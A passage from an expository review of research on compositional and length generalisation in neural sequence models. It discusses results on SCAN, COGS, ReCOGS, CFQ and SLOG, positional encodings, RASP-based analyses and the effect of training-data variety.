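| SCAN, outputs over 26 actions | 0% | 30% | 72% | 21% | 100% |
| CFQ, average of three hard splits | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

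On PCFG SET, each change helped. On COGS, ordinary training choices account for nearly all of the rise to 81%, and sharing layers slightly lowered the score. None of the changes made much difference on the CFQ splits, where the combinations in test questions differ sharply from those in training. Poor settings therefore explain much of the early transformers' failure on some benchmarks but almost none of it on others.

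### Why random splits hide these differences

Nearly all of these models score about equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution, even when they differ widely on other data. COGS models that scored 62% and 80% on the compositional test both scored 100% on ordinary validation data, and so did SCAN models that scored 21% and 100% on longer outputs.

It is hard to choose a model by validation accuracy, which reaches its ceiling early, while compositional accuracy may still be climbing. In some COGS runs, early stopping would have selected a network with less than half the compositional accuracy it eventually reached. Loss, the error measure that training minimises, can mislead even when measured on compositional examples. On COGS and CFQ, loss on the compositional test rose along with accuracy, because the networks grew more confident in their remaining wrong answers.

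The alternative is to select models by their compositional test score. Csordás and colleagues used the COGS test set to study the effect of stopping because they had no other compositional data, and where they tried several scaling schemes, they reported the best. Scores chosen this way can overstate what someone would get without seeing the test set, though selecting by ordinary validation can understate what a standard model can learn. Csordás and colleagues recommend that datasets include a separate compositional validation set. This is easy to do for length, by using moderately long examples for validation and the longest for testing.

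### Knowing when to stop

Every architecture had trouble with length. Dessì and Baroni's convolutional network scored close to zero on SCAN's length split, because it learns a separate embedding for each position and never trains those beyond the longest training sequence. A low score on longer outputs can mean that the decoder wrote the wrong actions, or that it wrote the right ones but stopped too early. No training output in the length split is longer than 22 actions, so a network can fit the data by learning where outputs end instead of what completes them. Researchers call this the end-of-sequence problem.

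Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, separated errors in content from errors in deciding when to stop. They trained some models with an end marker and others without one, then cut every output at the best length so that only the content counted. In a language of nested brackets, they tested LSTMs on sequences ten times longer than those in training. Models trained with the marker scored between 60% and 68% on choosing the correct closing bracket, while those trained without it scored between 86% and 98%. Learning to predict the end therefore also made the content worse. The internal states of the marker-trained LSTMs drifted steadily with position, and beyond the training length they left the region where the network's learned transitions worked.

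The standard SCAN length split is also difficult because its training set has no phrase of the form "around left thrice", while about 80% of the test commands contain one. "Walk around left thrice" alone needs 24 actions, which is over the training limit. Newman and colleagues therefore made further splits with higher limits on training length.

| Model and training | Tested with | Limit 22 | Limit 26 |
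|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, end marker | own stopping point | 16% | 61% |
| LSTM, end marker | correct length | 18% | 71% |
| LSTM, no end marker | correct length | 61% | 83% |
| Transformer, end marker | own stopping point | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer, end marker | correct length | 53% | 76% |
| Transformer, no end marker | correct length | 58% | 82% |

At a limit of 26, a transformer gets no commands right when it has to determine where its output ends, but it produces the correct actions for 76% of commands when it is given the output length.

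Csordás and colleagues traced the transformer's stopping problem mainly to absolute positions. With relative positions and shared layers, their model reached 100% accuracy at a limit of 26 while predicting the end marker itself. With relative positions alone, accuracy was at least 94% at every limit from 27 upwards. At the original limit of 22, both versions reached only 20%, because relative positions solved the stopping problem but did not make up for the missing combination of "around" and "thrice".

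Stopping too early is also a smaller problem on other tasks. In the PCFG productivity test, Hupkes and colleagues found that 22% of the LSTM's wrong outputs were fragments of the right answer, compared with 6% for the convolutional network and 8% for the transformer. Newman and colleagues found no consistent benefit from leaving out the end-of-sequence marker in German–English translation. Models can also stop too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes image-captioning models, trained on long captions, that keep writing after they have covered everything in the picture.

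### When transformers generalise to longer inputs

Later work has concentrated on decoder-only transformers, which read the input and write the output as one continuous sequence. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of handling position on ten tasks, including SCAN and PCFG SET. Most tasks used training lengths up to 20 and test lengths up to 40. Absolute encodings did badly, and so did rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on position. Rotary encoding did badly even though it is relative in principle and large models such as LLaMA use it. ALiBi, which reduces attention in proportion to distance, fell in between. The best explicit scheme was T5's, which learns an adjustment for each distance and treats all large distances alike. Models with no position encoding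 did as well as those using T5's scheme, or better.

Attention by itself ignores order, but that last result is possible because a decoder lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If attention at position t spreads evenly over all t tokens, the start marker gets a weight of 1/t, from which the next step can recover t. An encoder lets every token attend to every other, so it lacks this signal and still needs an explicit position encoding. Even in a decoder, leaving out the encoding does not fully solve the problem of handling sequences longer than those in training. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports that a model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained without position encoding on sequences of 2,048 tokens, still predicted text less well beyond that length.

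The task matters as much as the encoding. A transformer trained to copy short strings can usually copy longer ones if no symbol repeats, but often fails if some do. This may be because it finds its place in the string by looking up the symbol it has just written, which stops working when that symbol occurs twice. Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that can be solved by a short program in RASP-L, a restricted programming language modelled on the operations of a transformer.

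Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of this for an idealised learner. The argument runs as follows:

1. For each n, the learner picks a transformer that can read n tokens and reproduces the target function f on all inputs of length up to n/2.
2. Among the transformers that fit, it picks one with a nearly minimal penalty. The penalty grows with the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention that depends on position alone.
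3. Suppose one fixed algorithm of the right kind computes f at every length, using position only through repeating patterns or short distances. The penalty then stays bounded as n grows.
4. A bounded penalty leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, and long enough training inputs rule out all the wrong ones. Beyond some n, every chosen transformer is correct up to length n.

Huang and colleagues used C-RASP to find out which functions qualify. Programs in this related language count earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. The guarantee applies to any task with a C-RASP program. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, showed that the language matches the abilities of a class of transformers with limited numerical precision, and that it predicts how many layers a model needs to generalise on one family of tasks. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory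 for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) adds a procedure for deciding whether a given regular language (a pattern that a finite-state machine can recognise) has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, transformers generalised reliably on regular languages with a C-RASP program, but their accuracy on the others collapsed just beyond the training length.

The original theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be. Two papers from autumn 2026 address this. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* gives a computable bound on the number of examples needed for certain classes of C-RASP task. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* proves that if two fixed-precision transformers give the same output on every input up to a certain length, they also give the same output on all longer inputs.

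These theorems come closer than any benchmark score to the kind of guarantee that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, but they cover particular tasks and assume idealised learning. Ordinary training does not explicitly minimise the penalty, though Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights tend to keep its position term small. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that, in practice, models still rarely generalise reliably to inputs many times longer than those in training, even with carefully tuned position encodings. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites growing evidence that larger models and more training examples often make no decisive difference.

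### Ordinary settings or built-in priors?

Some of these gains count as evidence about standard models only if relative positions and shared layers are ordinary settings. The case is stronger for relative positions, which came from general work on translation and language modelling and were adopted in widely used models for reasons unrelated to compositional tests. They rest on the assumption that a word's neighbours matter more than its place in the document, which is true of most text.

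Shared layers are closer to a built-in prior. The Universal Transformer, which uses them, was also a general-purpose design, but Csordás and colleagues justify using it on the grounds that operations should be reusable in any order, which is an assumption about composition. A strict reader could exclude it and still have much of the evidence. The rise on COGS requires neither shared layers nor relative positions. On PCFG productivity, 15 of the 35 points gained came from longer training and scaling, 13 from shared layers and 7 from relative positions. On SCAN's longer outputs, about 70 of the 100 points depend on relative positions.

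Chaabouni and colleagues provide a clearer case of a built-in prior. They modified the transformer to imitate the features that seemed to help convolutional networks on SCAN. They added a gate, a single learned number per layer that scales the output of self-attention, and a learned adjustment for distance, similar to T5's. Together, these changes raised accuracy on "jump" from 3.4% to 43.0% and left "around right" at 92.6%. Changing the attention without adding the gate brought no improvement.

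### From SCAN to translation

Chaabouni and colleagues then tested whether the modification that helped on SCAN also improved natural-language translation. On German–English, with plenty of data, it made almost no difference. The modified model scored 34.66 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the plain transformer scored 34.64. Another variant, which replaced self-attention with convolution, raised accuracy on "jump" to 25.7% but lowered BLEU to 33.44, so a change that improves results on SCAN can make translation worse.

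The modified model did help where data were scarce, improving BLEU by a relative 3.6% to 13.1% for translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala. The absolute gains were small, and the translations remained poor. English to Nepali had the largest relative improvement, with BLEU rising from 4.43 to 5.01.

Chaabouni and colleagues also built a natural-language counterpart of the "jump" split from proceedings of the European Parliament. French places some adjectives before the noun and others after it, as in "nouvelle réponse" (new response) and "réponse spécifique" (specific response). They chose eight nouns and filtered about 1.5 million training sentences so that each noun appeared with only one adjective, and hence in one order. The 659 test sentences paired the nouns with adjectives that take the other order. The modified model got both the noun and the adjective right 14% more often,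 in relative terms, than the plain transformer.

Whenever a plain transformer produced both target words, it put them in the correct order. When it failed, it often dropped the adjective or chose a synonym that fitted the order it had seen with that noun, translating "good solution" as "solution adéquate" instead of "bonne solution". Some of these translations are acceptable, and an ordinary measure of translation quality would barely reflect that the model had avoided the new combination.

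## Can standard models interpret sentence structures they have not met?

Most of the tests so far held back a word or a pair of words, but people also understand new arrangements of whole phrases. The *COGS* dataset (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests both abilities on a simplified fragment of English. The model translates each sentence into its logical form, a formula representing who did what to whom.

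### From a hedgehog to a cake on a table

Kim and Linzen generated the sentences from a grammar, so they could control exactly what the 24,155 training examples contained. "Hedgehog", for instance, appears in training only as a subject, in a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake". Its logical form is

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

Each x stands for a thing or an event, and its number is the position of the matching word, counting from zero. So x1 is the hedgehog, x2 is the eating and x4 is the cake. The asterisk marks a noun that follows "the". The agent is whoever acts, and the theme is whatever the action affects.

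At test time the hedgehog becomes the object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog":

`*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2, x1) AND like.theme(x2, x4)`

Training contains many sentences with this structure. Only the word's use as an object is new, so a model can succeed by filling a familiar template. This is lexical generalisation, the use of a known word in a position where it never appeared in training, and 18 of the 21 kinds of test item require it. In some, a word seen only by itself in training, such as "shark", appears in a sentence. In others, a verb seen only in active sentences appears in the passive. Some depend on the class of the verb. After training on "A cobra helped a dog", the model must work out that the cobra in "The cobra froze" is a theme, because freezing happens to it.

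The other three kinds require structural generalisation, the use of a known phrase structure in a position where that structure never appeared. In the most discussed case, prepositional phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects during training. "Noah ate the cake on the plate" becomes

`*cake(x3); *plate(x6); eat.agent(x1, Noah) AND eat.theme(x1, x3) AND cake.nmod.on(x3, x6)`

where "nmod" marks a noun's modifier. The test sentences put the modified noun in the subject position. "The cake on the table burned" should become

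`*cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)`

A learner cannot produce this formula by swapping words in a familiar one. It has to infer that "the cake on the table" is a noun phrase like "the cake" and can appear wherever "the cake" can.

The last two structural tests are of productivity. The training sentences nest clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced") and prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table") up to two levels deep, and the test sentences nest them three to twelve levels deep.

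Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two LSTMs, one of which reads the sentence in both directions, and ran each five times.

| Test | Transformer | LSTM | Two-way LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences like those in training | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| All 21 kinds | 35% | 32% | 16% |
| Active verb to passive | 99% | 48% | 45% |
| Common noun, object to subject | 87% | 51% | 28% |
| Common noun, subject to object ("hedgehog") | 31% | 18% | 5% |
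| Prepositional phrase, object to subject | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deeper nested clauses | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deeper nested prepositional phrases | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Many of the lexical scores were also low, but they rose with more training data. The original training set has one example for each held-back word. With a hundred, the transformer's overall score rose from 35% to 63% and its score on the hedgehog case from 31% to 86%, while all three structural scores stayed at zero. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better on average.

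Better training settings also helped with the lexical kinds but not the structural ones. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) collected figures showing that the tuned transformer of Csordás and colleagues, which raised the overall score to 81%, got 95% on the lexical kinds and zero on each structural kind. Only three of the 21 kinds are structural, so a model can fail every structural item and still score almost 86%. An overall COGS score is therefore little guide to how well a model handles new structures.

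### Measuring how new the combinations are

A linguist could name the COGS gaps. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, instead sought a numerical measure of how far the combinations in a test set depart from those in training. Their dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 English questions, largely about films, each paired with a query in the database language SPARQL. They generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules they used for each. The atoms are the individual rules, and the compounds are the ways those rules combine.

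They illustrate the idea with two training questions, "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and two test questions, "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets have the same atoms in the same proportions: two verbs, two question patterns and the same names. But training never combines "who" with "produce" or "did" with "direct". If p is a compound's share of the training set and q is its share of the test set, the compound divergence is

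1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9

with the sum taken over all compounds. When the two sets have the same compounds in the same proportions, the sum is 1 and the divergence is 0. When they share no compounds, every term is 0 and the divergence is 1. That is the result for the four questions above, if only the pairings of verb and question pattern count.

Now suppose we add a few questions with the missing pairings, until each makes up 5% of the training set. The sum becomes 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or about 0.79, and the divergence drops to 0.21. The drop is steep because the small exponent on p makes a compound's presence in training matter far more than its frequency.

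Keysers and colleagues measured atom divergence in a similar way, but with an exponent of 0.5 on both shares, and kept it at or below 0.02. They then searched for splits with the highest possible compound divergence and reached about 0.7 on both CFQ and SCAN, compared with 0.44 for SCAN's split by output length.

| Model | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
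|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Keysers and colleagues also built splits between these extremes. On SCAN, accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2 and then fell. On CFQ, it began to fall at a lower divergence. Across the CFQ splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in a model's accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%. The most common mistake was leaving out part of the question. For example, the best model ignored "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name.

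*-CFQ* (2020) describes maximum-divergence splits as fair because training and test sets use the individual rules about equally often. It reports that accuracy falls as divergence increases in architectures designed for compositional generalisation too. Kim and Linzen argue, however, that a split chosen by an algorithm need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference, so it is hard to tell which ability a failing model lacks.

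*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) challenges the use of compound divergence as a general measure of difficulty. The study kept a SCAN-like test set fixed and added invented verbs and constructions to the training data. This raised compound divergence, because the new combinations never occur in the test set, but accuracy rose with it, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96. Divergence can grow because the test items are further from the training data, which lowers accuracy, or because the training data is broader, which raises it. The original finding that accuracy falls as divergence rises still holds for different splits of one dataset.

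### The case against the whole class of models

Yao and Koller state their general conclusion in the title of their 2022 paper, *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*. They tested BART and T5, two transformers pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. In the scores that Wu and colleagues reproduce, BART got 91% and T5 got 97% on the lexical kinds of generalisation in COGS. Both scored zero on nested clauses and on sentences where a prepositional phrase moves to the subject. On nested prepositional phrases, BART got 12% and T5 got 9%.

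The logical forms might have caused the failures, since they look nothing like ordinary English. Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, tested this by training BART to write each sentence's syntax tree instead. It scored 1%, 4% and 8% on the three structural kinds. When they gave BART the correct tree as input and trained it to write the logical form, it still failed on the structural kinds. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", BART's output meant roughly that the baby screamed the tray on the house. It had reused the pattern for modified objects, although "scream" takes no object. The best parsers with built-in tree structure scored at least 78% on every structural kind.

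SLOG, which Li and colleagues published in 2023, extends COGS with a wider range of structural cases. Its test sentences include subjects and indirect objects with modifiers, and questions that reach into an embedded clause, such as "Whom did a governor hope that William froze?". Moisio and colleagues found that small transformers always scored close to 100% on one type of active-voice question but got none of the subjects with relative clauses right. When Moisio and colleagues excluded those questions and the deepest nesting, the average was 27.7%.

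That unevenness is evidence against a general inability. Moisio and colleagues add that most of the studies behind the general claim used COGS or one of its variants, so a peculiarity of that task could be mistaken for a property of the models. Weißenhorn and colleagues did draw a conclusion about the whole class of models, but they allowed for another explanation. BART parses real text well, perhaps because real text contains a variety of structures that COGS lacks.

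### How the answer is written

Wu and colleagues accepted the scores but disputed that they measure how well a model grasps meaning. The same meaning can be written as many different formulas, but an answer counts as correct on COGS only if it matches one particular string. Wu and colleagues changed the formulas or the training sentences in ways meant to add no new meanings, then trained small LSTMs and transformers 20 times on each version.

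The smallest change was to shorten the variables in the COGS files, each of which consists of three tokens: an "x", an underscore and a number. Deleting the "x" and the underscore loses no information, but it raised the transformer's accuracy from 74.4% to 91.9% on names that move from subject to object. In the original training data, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most common name, follows one 4,279 times. Wu and colleagues suggest that the decoder had learned to predict an "x" where the correct output was a name. The deletion did little to improve accuracy on the structural kinds of generalisation.

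Length caused the models' trouble with nested sentences. Deeper nesting makes a sentence longer, and variables are numbered by word position, so long sentences need numbers that never occurred in training and whose embeddings are still random at test time. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples together and renumbered the variables, which produced longer sequences without deeper nesting. Adding up to 3,072 of these sequences to the training data made both architectures far better at handling new depths, and they surpassed the best published results.

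Kim and Linzen had argued that unfamiliar numbers could not be the whole problem. Only 0.5% of the errors on nested sentences had the right structure with the wrong numbers, whereas in 90.3% the model stopped too early. The two findings are compatible, since the glued examples give practice with long outputs as well as with high numbers. Kim and Linzen's own results also suggest that length is a problem. On ordinary test sentences, with no new nesting, their transformer got only 13% right when the answer had more than 95 tokens, so the zero scores on nested sentences are poor evidence about whether models can interpret new nesting.

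The models' failure when a prepositional phrase moves from the object to the subject is harder to explain away. In training, modified nouns come late in the sentence, so the modifier terms contain relatively high numbers and never come first after the semicolon. The correct answer for "The cake on the table burned" breaks both patterns, and none of the models' outputs put the modifier term first. To weaken these patterns, Wu and colleagues moved some modified objects to the front of their sentences and added the filler word "um" at various points in others. The transformer's accuracy rose from 0% to 20.5% and the LSTM's to 8.7%.

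Wu and colleagues got larger gains by adding phrases with participles, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", to both subjects and objects. The transformer reached 24.7% and the LSTM 54.9%. When they labelled these phrases in the formulas the same way as prepositional phrases, the scores were 82.7% and 88.7%. They concluded that the way variables were named was the main cause of the original scores of zero.

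Moisio and colleagues showed that most of this gain has a different source. With the shared label, "painting" behaves like another preposition, so the training data contain a subject with that structure and the test requires only lexical generalisation. For the version with separate labels, they reasoned that if position numbers and word order were the obstacle, participle phrases in subjects alone should help as much as phrases in both places. The transformer scored 32.0% with phrases in both places and 0.2% with phrases only in subjects. They attribute the gain to the greater variety of noun phrases, and later raised accuracy much further by adding more constructions.

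Numbering and order are therefore the likely cause of about 20 of the 100 missing points. They also affect SLOG questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", where a question mark in the formula stands for the unknown person. Models that wrote the terms in sentence order used the question mark more than once in 63.2% of their answers. That figure fell to 18.1% when the formula introduced the jacket before the act of returning it.

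Wu and colleagues used their findings to build a revised benchmark, ReCOGS. It includes the glued, reordered and "um" sentences, replaces position numbers with random ones, and accepts any consistent renumbering of the variables and any order of the terms. Transformers averaged 4.5% and LSTMs 13.4% on the moved prepositional phrase. Both architectures did better overall when Wu and colleagues restored the position numbers, so these had also been helping the models tell things apart.

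A change of notation can also make the task too easy. Qiu and colleagues published a version of COGS without variables in 2022, and models scored much higher on it. This version represents "A zebra needs to walk" as `need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`. Wu and colleagues point out that this means a zebra needs a zebra to walk, possibly a different one. Part of the improvement came from models no longer having to track whether two mentions refer to the same individual.

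### Do the training data determine the answer?

A learner that has seen prepositional phrases only on objects could reasonably infer that they belong only there. Natural languages treat subjects and objects differently in many ways, and children presumably learn some of these differences from what they never hear. Wu and colleagues concede for these reasons that moving the phrase to a new position may not be a fair test, though they still think it worth studying.

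They take their notion of fairness from a 2019 paper by Geiger and colleagues. Its baseline is a simple learner that keeps a table of each operation it has seen, such as joining a subject to a verb phrase, and the kinds of input that operation received. A training set is fair if, after training, the table covers everything the test needs. All simple noun phrases have logical forms of the same shape, so the table covers a hedgehog in object position. "The cake on the table" has a logical form of a different shape, and the table has no entry for it as a subject. By this standard, all three kinds of structural generalisation in COGS are unfair.

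Jabbar and colleagues (2025) called the test with the moved prepositional phrase ill-posed. They made a lexical case harder by making the contexts of the test word less like those of other words in its class, and they made the structural case easy by adding some of the test sentences to the training data. Moisio and colleagues reply that these experiments show only that some cases are harder than others.

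Moisio and colleagues' main reply is that Geiger and colleagues introduce their condition as sufficient for fairness but then describe it as a minimal requirement. If the condition is sufficient, a model's failure on a test that meets it can't be blamed on an unfair test, but a test that doesn't meet it may still be fair. Treating the condition as necessary would rule out structural generalisation altogether, and people plainly manage it. Moisio and colleagues give the example of a sentence whose subject runs to dozens of words, about a hedgehog that ate most of a cake and fell asleep in its burrow. Few readers can have met a subject with exactly that structure, but they understand it anyway.

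The logical point is sound, but the comparison with people is weaker than it seems. An adult reader has met thousands of complicated subjects, whereas the COGS training data contain no subjects with a prepositional phrase. Kim and Linzen acknowledged this gap in 2020. In a corpus of speech to children, they found such phrases on the subject of a statement 13 times and on the object more than 100 times, along with many fragments such as "a disk from a game". They noted that it remained to be tested whether people could interpret such subjects without any of this evidence.

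In *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026) analysed the COGS data without training any model. They worked out which distinctions a learner must ignore before the training set supports each kind of test item. The training set supports none of the hedgehog items if the learner keeps every distinction, but 99.8% of them if the learner treats agent, theme and recipient as one kind of slot. Under the same assumption, it supports 92.0% of the items with a moved prepositional phrase.

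So the hedgehog case, which passes the fairness condition, needs the same assumption as the case that fails it. As with "jump" in SCAN, the data don't settle either case without the learner's inductive bias. Nested clauses need an even milder assumption, that only the last link in a chain of grammatical relations matters, which supports 99.8% of them. The figure for nested prepositional phrases stays at 22% unless the learner also ignores the difference between "in", "on" and "beside". Maeda and colleagues chose these assumptions themselves, so their figures show what a learner could conclude from COGS but not what any network concludes.

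### A hand-written solution

Even a perfect training set would not help if transformers could not compute the answers. Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, addressed this possibility by writing a solution by hand. He used RASP, a relative of the languages RASP-L and C-RASP. A compiler can turn RASP programs into actual transformer weights. The task was the version of ReCOGS that keeps position numbers. The program works as follows:

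1. It tags every word with its possible parts of speech.
2. It compares the sentence with 19 flat patterns, such as a noun phrase, a verb of giving and two more noun phrases.
3. When it looks for the agent, theme or recipient, it skips any noun phrase that directly follows a preposition.
4. It writes the next token of the logical form, takes its own output back in as input, and repeats until the form is complete.

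In "The cake on the table burned", the third step skips "the table", leaving "the cake burned", which fits a familiar pattern. Bruns derived the patterns from sentence types that occur in the training data and added separate handling for embedded clauses.

The program got every ordinary test sentence right. It also scored 100% on every kind of generalisation, including nesting twelve levels deep, except the moved prepositional phrase. It scored 92.2% there, while trained transformers averaged 19.7%. The architecture can therefore represent a nearly complete solution, but ordinary training on these data does not find one.

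Bruns gave the program each word's part of speech, so its perfect lexical scores don't show how a network would learn that "hedgehog" is a noun. The program also handles sentences only up to a fixed length. Bruns did not work out how many layers and attention heads the compiled network would need.

Bruns's program also weakens a common reading of the benchmark. Kim and Linzen and, more strongly, Weißenhorn and colleagues took the structural failures as a sign that models need a bias towards tree structure. Bruns's program never builds a tree or treats "the cake on the table" as a unit. A high score on this task would therefore show behavioural systematicity, but it would not prove representational systematicity, meaning that the network represents phrases as reusable parts.

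Writing the program also led Bruns to predict that trained networks would make attraction errors, as linguists call them. Without the third rule, the program would take the noun nearest the verb as its subject, so it would read "The cake on the table burned" as saying that the table burned. Bruns examined outputs with exactly one mistake from ten trained transformers, using sentences with one verb and the agent to its left. Of 767 such mistakes, 765 concerned the agent, and 740 of those named the prepositional-phrase noun closest to the verb. Outputs with several mistakes remain unexplained.

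If trained transformers process sentences in this flat way, prepositional phrases should cause errors in other new positions too. Bruns took training sentences with verbs of giving and moved the phrase from the thing given to the person receiving it. The transformers averaged 13%. He then added those sentences to the training data, so that it included prepositional phrases on recipients as well as on objects, and tested the transformers on subjects again. They scored 22%, not significantly better than before. Adding one or two layers did not help either.

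## Does more varied training data make standard models systematic?

In SCAN's "jump" split, a network can learn how verbs behave from only three other verbs. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, tested whether this shortage caused the failures. They added new verbs such as "swim" and "clap", gave each its own action, and combined them with "left", "twice" and the other modifiers exactly as SCAN combines "walk". To keep the training set from growing, they discarded some of the original examples and gave every verb an equal share. "Jump" still appeared only once, as a bare command, and the test commands stayed the same.

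Accuracy rose with the number of verbs until both transformers and LSTMs, trained from scratch, were nearly perfect. With 100 verbs, the training set had 13,185 examples, or about 130 per verb. When ten verbs instead of one appeared only as bare commands, the best transformer still got 94.5% of 77,060 test commands right. In another variation, Patel and colleagues replaced the bare command with a single longer one, such as "jump twice". Networks trained with the original three verbs scored close to zero, but those trained with 100 verbs were again nearly perfect.

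Lake and Baroni inferred from the original failures that recurrent networks cannot extract systematic rules. But on this task, at least, ordinary LSTMs generalise to the held-out verb if the training data contain enough other verbs. Patel and colleagues still consider the inductive bias of standard models weaker than that of specialised architectures, which succeed with only three other verbs.

The number of verbs may also explain why the lexical tests in COGS, the English-to-formula dataset, were easier for transformers than the "jump" test. Besides the isolated words, the COGS training data contains 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 proper nouns that appear in full sentences. When Patel and colleagues removed such words from the training data while keeping its size at 2,500 examples, accuracy on the isolated words fell steadily.

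### Variety and quantity

Most ways of adding variety also add examples. Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, separately measured the effects of variety and of the number of examples. They trained a small transformer on SCAN, augmented with increasing numbers of artificial examples. These were made from existing examples but contained new words that behave like the old ones.

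| Augmentation | "Jump" | "Around right" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 19.9% |
| Twofold | 77.4% | 73.0% |
| Twentyfold | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| 200-fold | 99.9% | 99.0% |

They then cut the twentyfold data down to the size of the twofold data, keeping the larger vocabulary. Accuracy on "around right" was 96.1%, against 73.0% for the same number of examples with the smaller vocabulary. Restoring the discarded examples added only three more points, so the larger vocabulary accounts for most of the gain on SCAN.

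The gains were much smaller on GeoQuery, a set of 880 English questions about US geography paired with database queries. On a split that keeps every test query out of training, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 47.9% with twentyfold augmentation, but only to 45.7% with 200-fold augmentation. Keeping the larger vocabulary but cutting the number of examples gave 43.6% accuracy, lower than the 45.9% from twofold augmentation. Real questions pose other difficulties besides new words, and with so many words, each may have appeared in too few examples.

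Adding one kind of variety to the training data can also improve one kind of generalisation while harming another. Zhou and colleagues tested transformers on an expanded SCAN that allows any number of conjunctions, using commands up to twice as long as those in training. Accuracy was about 15% when the training limit was 62 words and over 80% when it was 250. But on a "jump" split of the same language, raising the maximum training length from 62 to 500 lowered accuracy from 47.3% to 16.7%. Training on long commands helps a network handle length but makes it harder for the network to work out what each word contributes.

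### Why more verbs help

Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022), in *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, proposed that more varied data helps because it makes memorising harder. In the "jump" split, "around left" combines with only four verbs ("walk", "run", "look" and "turn"), so a network can fit the data by storing four phrases. Each new verb adds another phrase to store, while the general rule stays as simple as before. In their experiments, adding 15 new verbs raised a transformer's accuracy on "jump" from 3.5% to 63.7%.

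The original transformer's errors fit this account. On 79.8% of test commands, it produced no JUMP and repeated an output from training. Sometimes only the verb was wrong, as when it answered "jump left twice" with LTURN WALK LTURN WALK. On more than 63% of the commands, however, the structure was wrong too. These networks therefore often failed to apply the modifiers correctly, as well as failing to produce the unfamiliar verb.

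If memorisation prevents systematic generalisation, encouraging it should lower accuracy even when the model eventually sees all the data. Zhou and colleagues tested this on GeoQuery by training on only a fifth of the examples for the first fifth of the steps, then gradually adding the rest. Accuracy fell from 42.4% with ordinary training to 24.8%. It fell to 1.7% when the early examples were instead limited to a fifth of the primitives. With twentyfold augmentation, ordinary training reached 47.9%, and the same two schedules reached 45.0% and 31.4% respectively.

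Training on more verbs also changes how the network represents "jump". In the first SCAN experiments, its embedding was far from those of the other verbs. Patel and colleagues found that it moved closer to them as the number of verbs grew, by three measures of distance. Zhou and colleagues measured each verb's position along the direction in which all the embeddings vary most. After training on the original data, "jump" was at −0.84, while the other three verbs lay between 0.02 and 0.75. After twentyfold augmentation, all four lay between 0.41 and 0.75.

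Neither study explains why training moves "jump" there when the word still occurs only by itself. The bare command may be the reason. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a network could learn to treat a new word like others if the word shares either many contexts with one of them or a single context with many of them. The bare command is a single context that "jump" shares with every added verb. A network that has to learn a hundred such commands may handle them all in the same way, which would pull the embedding of "jump" towards those of the other verbs.

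In another experiment, Patel and colleagues first trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then continued training on the original SCAN data, which contain three other verbs and "jump" only on its own. When they let every weight change, the network generalised very poorly. When they froze the encoder and decoder, so that only the embeddings and the output layer could change, it generalised nearly perfectly. The frozen weights already contained rules that work for any verb, so training only had to find an embedding for "jump" that those rules could use. Freezing is a deliberate intervention, so this does not count as a success of ordinary training. The failure without freezing shows that a network can lose a general solution when it is trained further on data that don't require one.

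### How many examples each verb needs

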